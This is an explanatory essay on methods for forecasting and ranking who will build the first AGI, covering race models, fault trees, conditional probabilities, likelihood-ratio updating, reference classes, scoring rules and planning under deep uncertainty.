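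Regulation helps the developers it does not cover. In September 2026 five AI developers, including OpenAI and Google, and the chipmaker Nvidia joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model the accord does not slow the race, but a common limit on the computing power labs devote to research would stretch the 18 months to 69. That is almost a fourfold slowdown, about as large as the fall in the company rate from 0.2 to 0.05 that made the government the favourite. The 18 months is an assumption, so neither figure is a forecast, but the difference would give a state laboratory or a foreign company outside the rule another 51 months to catch up. If only one company held back, its rivals would also slow down, but by less. One of them might take the lead, but the company path would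 probably keep its place in the ranking.

A leader can pause and keep its place if its lead is large enough. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard, where a player who races while the other pauses gains speed but accepts a higher risk of catastrophe. The frontrunner's chance of winning follows an S-shaped curve that also depends on how uncertain the technology is. A common curve of this kind is 1/(1 + e^(−L/u)), where L is the lead in years and u is the uncertainty. For example, on this curve a two-year lead gives the frontrunner an 88% chance if u is 1 and 62% if u is 4. If a pause turns that lead into a one-year deficit, the chances fall to 27% and 44%. The laggard becomes the likelier winner in both cases, but the frontrunner's chance falls much less when the technology is more uncertain.

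#### Choosing past examples

Forecasters also assume that AGI resembles some past inventions more than others. Participants in the workshop on the US government received data on 35 American innovations, each classified as government-led or purely private. The government had led 78% of megaprojects, 63% of ambitious science and engineering projects and 57% of technologies with both civilian and military uses. It had led only 40% of general-purpose technologies and 23% of past AI developments.

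AGI arguably fits all five classes, so the choice of class can change whether a government or a company ranks first. Past AI developments are the closest to AGI in subject, but most cost far less than today's data centres, so the megaprojects are also worth considering. The five classes contain only 35 innovations in total, so none of the percentages is precise.

### Building a path from steps

Forecasters can also estimate a path's probability by listing the events it requires. A fault tree arranges such events in branches, as in a diagram of the reasons a car will not start. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree for how an AI that improves itself could become far more intelligent than people and cause a catastrophe.

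In the tree, an AND gate requires all of its events to happen, and an OR gate requires at least one. If the events are independent, the probability for an AND gate is the product of their probabilities. The probability for an OR gate is 1 minus the probability that none of its events happens. Barrett and Baum estimated no probabilities, because many were highly uncertain and careful estimates would have required much more research.

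Part of the tree covers how people might create the self-improving AI. One route is to emulate a whole human brain, which requires scanning a brain, translating the scan into digital form and running the simulation. Another, shown as a single box, is to base a design only partly on the brain.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of the three emulation steps a 60% chance and the partly brain-based design, treated as a single step, a 40% chance. Emulation then has a 22% chance (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) and ranks second. But the partly brain-based design also has requirements, such as good enough data about the brain and a way to combine it with other software. If the forecaster divided that path into three steps at 60% each, the two paths would tie. Dividing it into alternative designs would raise the estimate instead. If two independent designs each have a 30% chance, the chance that at least one works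 is 51%. Forecasters therefore can't fairly compare paths they have described in unequal detail.

Forecasters may not know whether to use an AND gate or an OR gate. Barrett and Baum mark some gates "AND/OR?" because researchers do not know whether an AI needs several safety measures or only one. The same doubt can apply to a path to AGI. Suppose a government has a 30% chance of hiring enough researchers and, independently, a 30% chance of acquiring a leading company's model. If it needs both, its probability of success is 9%, but if either is enough, it is 51%. Barrett and Baum suggest trying each possible gate, perhaps with a probability for each. If the two gates are equally likely, the overall probability of success is 30%.

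A tree can also show that a policy affects some routes more than others. Barrett and Baum suggest that review boards for risky research might work well against partly brain-based AI, which could need large, dedicated projects, but less well against a network of AIs that emerges from existing infrastructure such as the internet. If so, this kind of regulation would favour the emergent path. But a tree like this gives only the chance that a route works at some point. Several routes may work, so finding out which comes first also requires dates or arrival rates.

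#### Ten steps to 0.4%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assigned probabilities to the steps behind their 0.4% estimate for cheap, widely used AGI by 2043, and they made a second estimate for 2100. Each figure in the table is conditional on the steps above it.

| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AGI can learn faster than people | 40% | No longer an obstacle |
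| Running it costs less than US$25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Cheap, good robots exist at scale | 60% | 90% |
| Chip and power production expands massively | 46% | 99% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 95% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 95% |
| Depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 98% |
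| All steps | 0.4% | 41% |

Multiplying ten such numbers almost always produces a small result, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge. The main objection is that the steps are correlated, so success at one makes success at others more likely. If two steps each have a 50% chance and are independent, the chance of both is 25%. If success at the first raises the chance of the second to 90%, the chance of both is 45%.

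The difference grows with more steps. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by treating the race as six stages, each with a 50% chance of success. But a candidate who has got through five stages is probably stronger than he seemed at the start. If the chance had been 50% for the first stage and, after each success, 85% for the next, the answer would have been 22%.

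Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they avoided Silver's error by making every figure conditional. Their 46% for chips and power already assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, and they say it would otherwise be much lower. Conditioning can also lower a figure. They think progress towards AGI would make war and regulation more likely, for example because rival states would feel threatened. They add that the method isn't biased towards small numbers, since it gives 41% for 2100.

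They also suggest that anyone who still thinks some steps nearly always happen together should keep the probability of the least likely one and set the others to 100%. Doing this for robots and chip production raises the overall probability only from 0.4% to 0.7%, while doing it for all five technical steps raises it to 6%.

The reply is right that conditional probabilities account for correlation. But it is hard to estimate how fast a world that already has cheap human-level AI would build chip factories, and people who imagine that world badly will tend to give figures that fit the present. The list also includes war only as a possible cause of delay. A war could also lead a state to spend far more on AI, and leaving that out would understate the probability of the government path in particular.

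Someone who only wants to rank the paths can skip much of this work, because only the steps that differ between paths can change their order. If a company and a government need the same algorithms and chips, and are equally likely to get them, those steps lower both probabilities by the same proportion.

### Finding the comparisons that hold

Sensitivity testing means changing the assumptions and checking whether the conclusion changes. For a ranking of paths, it has four steps:

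1. List the assumptions behind the ranking, including the definition of AGI and the rule for who gets the credit.
2. Give each assumption a range that includes the values informed people defend.
3. Recalculate the ranking with each assumption at both ends of its range, and then with several changed at once.
4. Report only the comparisons that come out the same way every time, and name the assumptions that reverse the others.

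Changing several assumptions at once is necessary because two small changes can together reverse the order even when neither does so alone. In the first example, companies had a rate of 0.2, the government started in year 3, and companies won 63% of the time. If only the company rate changes, falling to 0.15, companies win 54% of the time. If only the government's start changes, moving to year 2, companies win 55%. With both changes, companies win 46%.

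Gan's results show that a conclusion can hold under one test and fail under another. Labs that race each other run a higher risk of catastrophe than labs under a common rule, partly because they compete for commercial leadership and partly because each bears only some of the danger it creates. The share of this gap attributed to competition depends on which cause Gan removes first. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, removing competition first closes over 90% of the gap, while averaging over both orders attributes 65% to competition. When that chance is 25%, the figures are 69% and 44%, so competition explains most of the gap if it is removed first but less than half on average.

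The ranges below are illustrative, and every path starts now.

| Path | Lowest rate a year | Highest rate a year |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Government | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Independent open projects | 0.005 | 0.03 |
| Emergence | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| Accident | 0.002 | 0.01 |

Six of the ten pairwise comparisons hold throughout these ranges. The company path is always ahead of the other four, and the government path is always ahead of emergence and accident. The ranges for governments and open projects overlap, so the forecaster should leave that pair unranked unless the two rates are linked. For example, if methods spreading quickly would raise both rates, the lowest government rate might never occur with the highest open-project rate, and the government path could be ahead in every realistic case.

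The company path's probability is 44% when its rate is lowest and all the others are highest, and 91% in the opposite case. With these ranges, the forecaster can report that a company is the most likely builder of the first AGI, but not that a company is more likely than all the other paths combined.

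## Updating and scoring a ranking

Evidence changes the order of two paths only if it is more probable on one path than on the other. The likelihood ratio is its probability on one path divided by its probability on the other. Suppose a state is three times as likely to build a huge AI data centre on the path where it builds the first AGI as on the path where a company does. The data centre then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of the government path over the company path.

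If forecasters would expect a piece of news equally on both paths, its likelihood ratio is 1 and the order of the paths doesn't change. A new record on a mathematics benchmark is roughly neutral in this way, since AI would probably keep improving no matter who was going to build AGI first. General progress stops being neutral if it is so fast that a government has no time to start an AGI project.

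### A worked update

Suppose a forecaster considers only three paths and starts with 70% for companies, 20% for governments and 10% for open source (the numbers here are illustrative). New evidence then appears that is three times as likely if a government wins as if either of the others does. The forecaster multiplies the government's 20 by 3, which gives 70, 60 and 10, and divides each number by their total, 140. Later evidence is twice as likely if a government wins, so the forecaster repeats the calculation with a ratio of 2.

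| | Company | Government | Open source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| After evidence with a ratio of 3 | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| After further evidence with a ratio of 2 | 35% | 60% | 5% |

The government path takes the lead once the combined ratio passes 70/20, or 3.5. That threshold depends on the starting figures. If they had been 36%, 34% and 30%, a ratio of 1.06 would have been enough. If they had been 95%, 4% and 1%, it would have taken a ratio of almost 24. Someone who has only the ranking can therefore see that the news favours governments, but not whether it favours them enough to swap the first two entries.

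The second ratio has to account for the first piece of evidence. If a newspaper reports that a ministry is planning an AGI laboratory and the minister then announces it, the announcement adds little, so its ratio might be 1.1 instead of 2. Companies would then stay ahead, 48% to 45%.

The absence of a sign is evidence too. Suppose a sign has a 60% chance of appearing by 2028 if a government is going to win, and a 10% chance otherwise. If it appears, its ratio is 6, and the original forecast moves to 35%, 60% and 5%. If it does not appear, the ratio is 40/90, or 0.44, and the original forecast moves to 79%, 10% and 11%, which puts governments behind open source. Absence is evidence only if the sign has a deadline and people would notice it if it appeared.

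### Signs for and against each path

The ratios in the next table are rough judgements, not measurements. Each divides the chance of seeing the sign if the named path produces the first AGI by the chance of seeing it if another path does. A ratio below 1 means the sign counts against the path.

| Path | Sign | Ratio | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | The best open-weight models fall more than a year behind | 2 | Outsiders have weaker models to build on |
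| Company | A company's AI does most of its research unaided | 1.5 | It speeds up the leader, but could happen before AGI on most paths |
| Company | A law or disaster stops the leading companies' training for a year | 1/3 | Everyone else gets time to catch up |
| Government | A state moves hundreds of AI researchers to a secure site | 10 | States rarely do this unless they mean to direct the work |
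| Government | A legislature gives one AGI project US$10 billion or more | 4 | It shows intent, but companies might do the work |
| Government | A rival country seems about to take the lead | 2 | It gives a motive, but the state might only subsidise companies |
| Government | AI makes companies' research ten times faster before any state project starts | 1/4 | Little time remains to start one |
| Open source | An independent group publishes a model that beats every closed one | 10 | Open models have so far come out behind |
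| Open source | A published method cuts the computing power needed a hundredfold | 3 | Volunteers can afford it, though companies can use it too |
| Open source | Companies stop publishing the weights of their best models | 1/4 | Volunteers lose their usual starting point |
| Emergence | Agents from many firms solve problems that one model with the same facts and computing power cannot | 5 | The gain must come from the interaction |
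| Emergence | Agents routinely hire and pay agents they have not dealt with before | 3 | Members of the network have a reason to cooperate |
| Emergence | Single models beat teams at nearly all work | 1/5 | A network has little left to add |
| Accident | A product built for one purpose turns out to do many jobs its makers never tested | 4 | Makers can evidently overlook broad ability |
| Accident | Training a near-leading model costs under US$1 million | 2 | More firms with other aims can do it, but so can volunteers |
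| Accident | Developers correctly predict what several new generations of models can do | 1/3 | Surprises become rarer |

Signs for the company path are weak because companies already lead, and a forecaster would expect most good news about them anyway. Emergence and accident have stronger signs but usually start from much lower probabilities. A likelihood ratio of 5 raises a path from 2% to only 9%.

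Several of the government signs come from reasons that forecasters and policy experts gave in *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development*. Three of the 11 participants thought a strong Chinese challenge would make a government-led project more likely, and three expected the government to acquire a system only after someone else had built it. A takeover is therefore an ambiguous sign. If it happens a year before AGI, it strongly favours the government path, but if it follows a startling test result, a company may already have built AGI.

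#### Signs that appear too late

All the signs in the table could appear in advance, though a government might hide some of them. According to Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, the leaders of the US Congress gave the Manhattan Project what amounted to a blank cheque in February 1944 while knowing almost nothing about it. The public budget would not have revealed that the US was building an atomic bomb.

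Other signs appear only after AGI has been built, when they can still settle who gets the credit but are too late to help anyone decide what to prepare for. Investigators could learn from training logs when a system first met the threshold, and from planning documents whether its makers expected it to. They could also learn from declassified files that a state laboratory got there before the company credited with it. In October 2025 the median forecast on Metaculus was that historians would eventually date the first AGI to 1,334 hours, or about eight weeks, before the public learned of it. The middle half of the forecast ran from 11 days to nearly eight months. During that gap, people would still be updating a ranking of paths to AGI even though it already existed.

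### Precedents as starting points

A likelihood ratio updates an initial probability, which forecasters often take from history. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme are the usual precedents for a government win. Stine compares them with US federal research on energy technology, which began in earnest after the 1973 oil crisis and which people generally consider less successful. In 2008 dollars, the Manhattan Project cost about US$22 billion over five years, Apollo US$98 billion over 14, and energy research US$118 billion over 35.

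The energy programmes received the most money in total, but their peak share of GDP was only a quarter of that of the bomb or Moon programme. Stine also points out that the bomb and the Moon landing were single, concrete goals with the government as the customer, whereas energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and its products had to sell.

AGI falls somewhere between the two. A state that wanted it for defence would be its own customer, but people do not agree on what AGI is, and most of the demand for AI is commercial. The Manhattan Project is therefore good evidence of how fast a state can move with a clear target, but much weaker evidence of how often states reach a technology first. It is also famous because it worked, and a list of precedents that leaves out the energy programmes will overstate how well governments have done.

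A public project and a company raced to sequence the human genome. The public Human Genome Project had been under way for about ten years when Craig Venter founded Celera in 1998 and announced that it would finish within three years, four years ahead of the public project. According to *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*, the public project responded by asking for more money and giving priority to a rough draft. In June 2000, after weeks of secret negotiations, the two sides announced their drafts together. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Reach Milestone in Mapping of Human Genome* called it a dead heat.

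Even in hindsight, it is hard to say which path this precedent supports. NHGRI's *2000*, a short history by the US government's genome institute, says Celera reached the draft "independently". But *Genomic Approaches to the Genetics of Alcoholism* reports that Celera combined its own results with data from the public project, which published its data freely as it went. A forecaster could count the race as evidence for governments, for companies or, because the public data was free, for open projects. The race also shows that progress on one path can speed up another, as Celera's entry improved the company path's chances but also pushed the public project to work faster.

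Linux, the free operating system that Linus Torvalds began as a student in 1991, is the best-known success of open development. It is a precedent for an open project becoming dominant, but not for one being first. Linux now runs most of the world's web servers and, through Android, most of its smartphones. But it followed the design of Unix, which AT&T's Bell Labs had begun more than 20 years earlier, and companies later paid many of the programmers who improved it.

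Penicillin is the equivalent example for accidental discovery. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould had killed the bacteria in one of his dishes, but turning it into a usable drug took deliberate work by a team at Oxford more than a decade later. If AGI is similar, an accident might supply the clue and an intentional project might then build the system. The comparison may understate the probability of the accidental path, because training a neural network can produce a working ability, not just a hint of one. Famous cases like this also can't be used to estimate how often accidents lead to breakthroughs, because nobody has a list of all the accidents that led nowhere.

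### The reference class problem

Each precedent belongs to a class of similar events, and governments win more often in some classes than in others. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among these classes the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of it arise for other accounts of probability, not only for the frequency account with which it is often associated. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, distinguish the problem for a single case from the problem of making many predictions at once. The problem is easier with many cases, but the first AGI is a single case.

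Open Philanthropy's 2021 report on the probability of AGI by 2036 began with Laplace's rule of succession, under which the chance of success after N failures and no successes is 1/(N + 2). If each of the 64 years since AI research began in 1956 counts as one failed attempt, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036. But it also implies that the first researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. The report therefore replaced the 50% first-year chance with a much lower figure, and used four reference classes to limit it.

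| Reference class | First-year chance it suggests | How informative the report considers it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 | Most |
| Major technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 | Weakly |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
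| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

The class with the best data, mathematical conjectures, was the least relevant. Open Philanthropy combined the four classes by judgement instead of a formula, and chose a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a best guess of 1/300. After 64 years of failure, that guess becomes 1/364 for the next year, or about 4% by 2036. Counting researchers' work or computing power instead of years gave higher results. A weighted mixture gave 8%, and plausible choices gave anything from 1% to 18%.

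The report calls these choices subjective, and it leaves out all evidence about how close AI was to AGI. Its 8% was a starting point for updating in 2021, not a forecast to use now. The method is still useful for ranking paths because each class only has to support a rough limit and readers can see which choices matter most.

Forecasters can also weight classes by formula, such as the five from the workshop on the US government. Giving past AI developments 60% of the weight and the other four classes 10% each produces a 38% probability for the government path, while giving the 60% to megaprojects produces 65%. The workshop's tool, which used a regression, gave 59% when all five classes counted equally, with a 90% interval of 21–88%. Eight of the 11 participants raised their forecasts because of these data. Yet their final average was 34%, so they evidently gave a lot of weight to factors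 particular to AI.

The ranking also depends on how researchers classify each case. Aviation could count as private or state-led, because the Wright brothers invented the aeroplane without government direction, but American manufacturers built aircraft mainly for the state during the Second World War. Forecasters also have to avoid counting the same fact twice. A forecaster whose starting estimate relies on companies having built most past AI systems has already used part of the evidence that companies lead today.

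### Scoring a forecast

Once one path has led to AGI, a scoring rule gives each forecast a numerical score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) explain in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that a rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score.

A rule that awards the probability given to the winning path is not proper. Someone who believes 50%, 30% and 20% would expect 0.38 points for reporting those numbers (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), but 0.5 points for claiming to be certain of the first path. The logarithmic score corrects this by taking the natural logarithm of the probability given to the winner. Scores are zero or negative, and closer to zero is better. *Scoring Rules*, a chapter of an online textbook on forecasting, recommends this score above all others.

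| Forecast | Score if the first path wins | If the second wins | If the third wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% | −0.69 | −1.20 | −1.61 |
| 90%, 7%, 3% | −0.11 | −2.66 | −3.51 |

The two forecasts have the same ordering, so a test of the order alone would score them equally whatever happened. Under the logarithmic score, the second forecaster, who is more confident, scores higher if the first path wins and much lower otherwise. If the first forecaster exaggerated by reporting the second forecast, their expected score would fall from −1.03 to −1.55. Giving a path 0% is riskier still, because the score is minus infinity if that path wins, so anyone who puts accident last should give it at least a small probability.

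Two proper scoring rules can rank the same forecasters differently. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) notes that Metaculus uses the logarithmic score while the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for all the options. Suppose one person gives three paths 50%, 50% and 0%, another gives them 48%, 26% and 26%, and the first path wins. The first person does better on the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to the winner. The second does better on the Brier score, with 0.41 against 0.50 (lower is better), because they put less on any single losing path. Forecasters should therefore agree on a rule before they know the result.

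A single result is weak evidence of skill under either rule. If a company wins, the likelihood ratio favoring the 90% forecaster over the 50% forecaster is only 90/50, or 1.8. Ten independent questions would provide much stronger evidence. If the 50%, 30% and 20% probabilities were correct each time, the expected gap in total score would be about 5.2, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of roughly 180.

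### What can be scored before AGI arrives

The first AGI will arrive only once, so until then forecasters need short-term questions about each path. Manifold's question about a public "Manhattan Project" covers the government path. For emergence, forecasters could predict whether a network of agents will beat the best single model on a fixed set of tasks by the end of 2028. Each question needs a deadline and an answer that would favour one path over another. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question about government declarations of AGI had a deadline, but a yes would not have favoured governments over companies, because a statement about a company's system would have counted.

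In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues developed a way to choose such questions. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms.

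Their measure, the value of information, accounts for both the size of an update and its chance of happening. It can also be applied to a ranking of paths. In the example that began with governments at 20%, the sign with a 60% chance if a government wins and a 10% chance otherwise would move the probability of a government win by 16 percentage points on average. Suppose that moving researchers to a secure site has a 10% chance by the deadline if a government wins and a 1% chance otherwise. Its ratio is higher, 10 instead of 6, but its average effect is only about 3 points because it is unlikely in either case.

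The study was small, and forecasters spent no more than a minute on some of their estimates. Even the best question would, on average, have removed only about 6% of the uncertainty about extinction. Nobody has run the same exercise on who will build AGI, which may be easier to learn about in advance than whether people survive until 2100.

Forecasters can also check whether they update as they said they would. Someone who recorded in advance that they would put governments at 60% if the 2028 sign appeared and 10% if it didn't should report the matching figure after the deadline, unless other news has arrived. The average of the two figures, weighted by the chance of each outcome, should also equal the original forecast. The sign has a 20% chance of appearing, so the average is 20% of 60 plus 80% of 10, or 20%, which matches the original forecast. McCaslin and colleagues propose a similar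 follow-up when their questions start to resolve in 2030.

For questions without an early answer, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes reciprocal scoring, which scores forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' judgements. It gives quick feedback and a reason to think carefully about arguments that others find convincing. But the person who predicts the group best scores highest even if the whole group is wrong. Superforecasters expected AI progress to be much slower than it was, and a forecaster who correctly expected faster progress would have gained nothing under reciprocal scoring by saying so.

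## Choosing between an ordering, probabilities and unranked scenarios

A forecaster can give probabilities, which scoring rules require, rank the scenarios without giving probabilities, or describe them without saying which is more likely. Advocates of these three forms disagree about how much anyone can know about events years away, and about how readers use a forecast that omits probabilities or a ranking.

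### What forecasters lose by rounding

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the plan about a 30% chance of success. In writing, they told President Kennedy only that it had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean the odds were good. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) uses the story to introduce a test of how much such vagueness reduces accuracy.

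They took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence agency. The forecasts covered 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers divided the percentage scale into ranges and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its range. With three ranges, for example, every forecast from 67% to 100% became 83.3%. They then compared the Brier scores before and after rounding.

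Each set of ranges imitates a way officials express uncertainty. The set of two represents phrases such as "we assess", which imply only that something is probably true. The set of three represents low, moderate and high confidence, and the set of seven represents terms such as "likely" and "very unlikely". The table shows how much each set worsened the average Brier score.

| Forecasters | ODNI's seven terms | Seven equal ranges | Three ranges | Two ranges |
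|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The 562% figure exaggerates the harm, because a small increase in error is a large percentage when the original error is close to zero. If a forecaster gives 98% to something that then happens, the squared error is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 75% raises the error to 0.0625, more than 150 times as much, although both forecasts favoured the right answer. The median loss for superforecasters with two ranges was still large, at 142%.

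For most people, using ODNI's seven terms reduced accuracy by less than 1%. The study is therefore good evidence against reporting only that something is probable, but weak evidence that 72% is a better forecast than "about 75%". It also assumes that readers know which range each term covers, which they may not, because institutions define the same words differently. TU Delft's *Verbal Ambiguity and Numerical Uncertainty* explains that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "likely" for probabilities above 66%. An event with a 60% chance is likely by ODNI's definition, but the IPCC would call it "about as likely as not".

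Rounding matters most for the paths at the bottom of a ranking. The lowest of the seven equal ranges goes up to 14%, so a government path at 11% and a university path at 4% would both be rounded to 7% and lose their order. In this range, rounding made superforecasters' scores 86% worse on average. Across all forecasters, scores were only 3.4% worse on average, and the median score slightly improved. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that precision helped especially with very rare events, but the tournament shows this clearly only for the best forecasters. A 1% estimate for the accidental path is therefore much more useful from someone with a record of accurate forecasts at such small probabilities, but nobody has such a record on paths to AGI.

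Forecasting in the tournament was also much easier than forecasting AGI. Participants made their forecasts an average of 76 days before a question closed, and could learn from the results. Friedman and colleagues found much the same pattern at every time horizon in their data, but acknowledge that they can't extend it to forecasts several years ahead. Some critics would reject numbers for such forecasts. Keynes wrote of some uncertain matters that "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatsoever". Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) describe a common reply, that every event is unique in some way and that its uniqueness depends on the reference class. That is true, but the first AGI has hardly any close precedents, unlike an election.

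These objections are good reasons to give wide ranges, but not to leave out numbers. Someone who can't tell a 60% chance from an 80% chance can report "60–80%". That is still much more informative than "most likely", which could describe a path with a 25% chance.

### Where an ordering fits

The best argument for publishing only an ordering is that forecasters can give the comparisons they can defend without having to invent numbers. The US National Intelligence Council gave a similar reason in 2007 for preferring words to precise numbers, which it wrote "would imply more rigor than we intend".

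Researchers who advise governments on long-term planning include this position in a formal classification of uncertainty. Kwakkel, Walker and Marchau (2010), in *Classifying and communicating uncertainties in model-based policy analysis*, distinguish five levels between complete certainty and total ignorance. The table follows the summary in *Uncertainty Terminology* (Kwakkel, Mens and colleagues, 2011).

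| Level | What the analyst can do |
|---|---|
| 1. Recognised uncertainty | Admit to being unsure, without measuring how unsure |
| 2. Shallow uncertainty | List the possibilities and give them probabilities, which may be subjective |
| 3. Medium uncertainty | List the possibilities and rank them, without saying how much likelier one is than another |
| 4. Deep uncertainty | List the possibilities, without being able or willing to rank them |
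| 5. Recognised ignorance | Accept that a surprise is possible, without being able to list the possibilities |

An ordering of the AGI paths belongs at Level 3, but not all the paths fit there. The evidence for ranking companies above independent open projects is strong enough to support rough odds, so that comparison belongs at Level 2. Governments and independent open projects are hard to rank against each other, as are emergence and accident, so those pairs are closer to Level 4, where scenarios are left unranked. The catch-all entry for paths nobody has thought of is at Level 5.

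The level also depends on the forecaster. Level 2 allows subjective probabilities, so everyone who has entered a number on Metaculus has treated the question as Level 2. Someone with the same evidence who refuses to give a number is at Level 3 or 4. Level 3 is especially hard to maintain, because a few comparisons between the likelihood of each path and that of coin tosses or draws from a bag of balls turn an ordering into probability ranges.

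Even researchers who use the levels can find them hard to apply. *Theories of Uncertainty Communication* (Lammers, Ferrari and colleagues, 2024) reviews 413 experiments on how people respond to uncertainty. In one, a doctor described three possible outcomes and said it was impossible to predict which would happen. The review classes this as medium uncertainty, although the definition it quotes requires a ranking and the doctor gave none. Of the 413 experiments, 288 dealt only with shallow uncertainty, so there is much less research on how people understand a ranking without probabilities than on how they understand probabilities.

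Some of the same researchers have used schemes both with and without a level for rankings. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, in *Deep Uncertainty*, include one, but their examples of ranked alternatives are "virtually certain, very likely, likely", terms to which the IPCC attaches probabilities. van Dorsser, Walker and colleagues (2018), in *Improving the link between the futures field and policymaking*, use a four-level version without one. They match each level with a way to plan:

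- If the future is clear enough, choose the best policy for it.
- If there are several futures with known probabilities, manage the risks and benefits.
- If there are several plausible futures without probabilities, look for a policy that works well in most of them.
- If the future is unknown, choose a policy that can change as events unfold.

A planner who has only an ordering falls between the second and third methods. They can test a plan against every set of probabilities that fits the order, but for many decisions that range is too wide to show which plan to choose. Lammers and colleagues suggest that ranges or sets of probabilities may be able to represent medium uncertainty. If so, forecasters at Level 3 could publish ranges without losing any of the information in an ordering.

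### Planning without probabilities

People who prefer unranked scenarios think that arguing about odds can be a waste of time. *Managing deep uncertainty* (Kwakkel, 2017) describes deep uncertainty as a situation where the parties to a decision do not know or cannot agree on how a system works, how likely the possible futures are, and how much the outcomes matter. Parties who will never agree on the odds may still agree on a plan that works acceptably whichever of them is right.

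Suppose a government can afford one of three plans, and its analysts estimate how much each would save, in millions of dollars (all illustrative).

| Plan | A company builds AGI first | A government does | Anyone else does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit company laboratories | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| Inspect state laboratories | 5 | 60 | 5 |
| Train an emergency team for dangerous AI from any source | 35 | 35 | 30 |

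If the plan must save at least 25 in every scenario, only the emergency team qualifies, and choosing it requires no probabilities. When good probabilities are available, however, this requirement can rule out a plan that saves more on average. If the three scenarios have chances of 85%, 10% and 5%, the audits save 43.5 on average and the team about 35.

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed a more elaborate version called robust decision making, which often uses thousands of simulated futures. Analysts propose a plan, find the futures in which it fails, identify what those futures have in common, and revise the plan. They can then ask how likely certain conditions would have to be for a different plan to be better. In the example, if a government is twice as likely to build AGI first as "anyone else", the audits do better on average than the emergency team only when the company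 path is more than 64% likely. People who can't agree on an exact probability might still agree on whether it is above 64%.

The weakness of this approach is that leaving out a scenario has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. Suppose someone adds a fourth scenario, in which a network of agents becomes generally intelligent and the emergency team saves only 10. No plan now saves 25 in every case. The planners can lower their minimum or drop the new scenario as too unlikely, but dropping it requires a judgement about probability.

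*From AGI to ASI*, by Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind, discusses four pathways from AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI): scaling up AGI, new kinds of AI, large collectives of agents, and AI that improves itself. It stresses the uncertainties instead of assigning probabilities to the pathways. This suits its subject, since the pathways may happen in parallel. If two of them contributed to the first superintelligence, the question of which one produced it might have no answer, and their probabilities could properly add up to more than 100%. A forecaster can avoid this problem for the paths to AGI by dividing them according to who builds it.

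Leibo and colleagues do judge how likely other developments are. They call it "highly likely" that cheap, widely available AI would lead to standardised cognitive work that buyers can get from interchangeable suppliers. They also estimate that effective computing power, which combines better hardware, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They warn that errors in such estimates compound so quickly that a median forecast may not be very informative for decisions. That is a good reason not to rely on a median alone, but a wide range of probabilities would show this uncertainty.

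*The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, presents five scenarios with two endings each, ranging from a plateau in AI progress to an intelligence explosion. CFG built them from nine yes-or-no factors, such as whether AI automates AI research and whether one developer is at least a year ahead. These factors have 512 possible combinations. CFG's researchers discarded those they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest.

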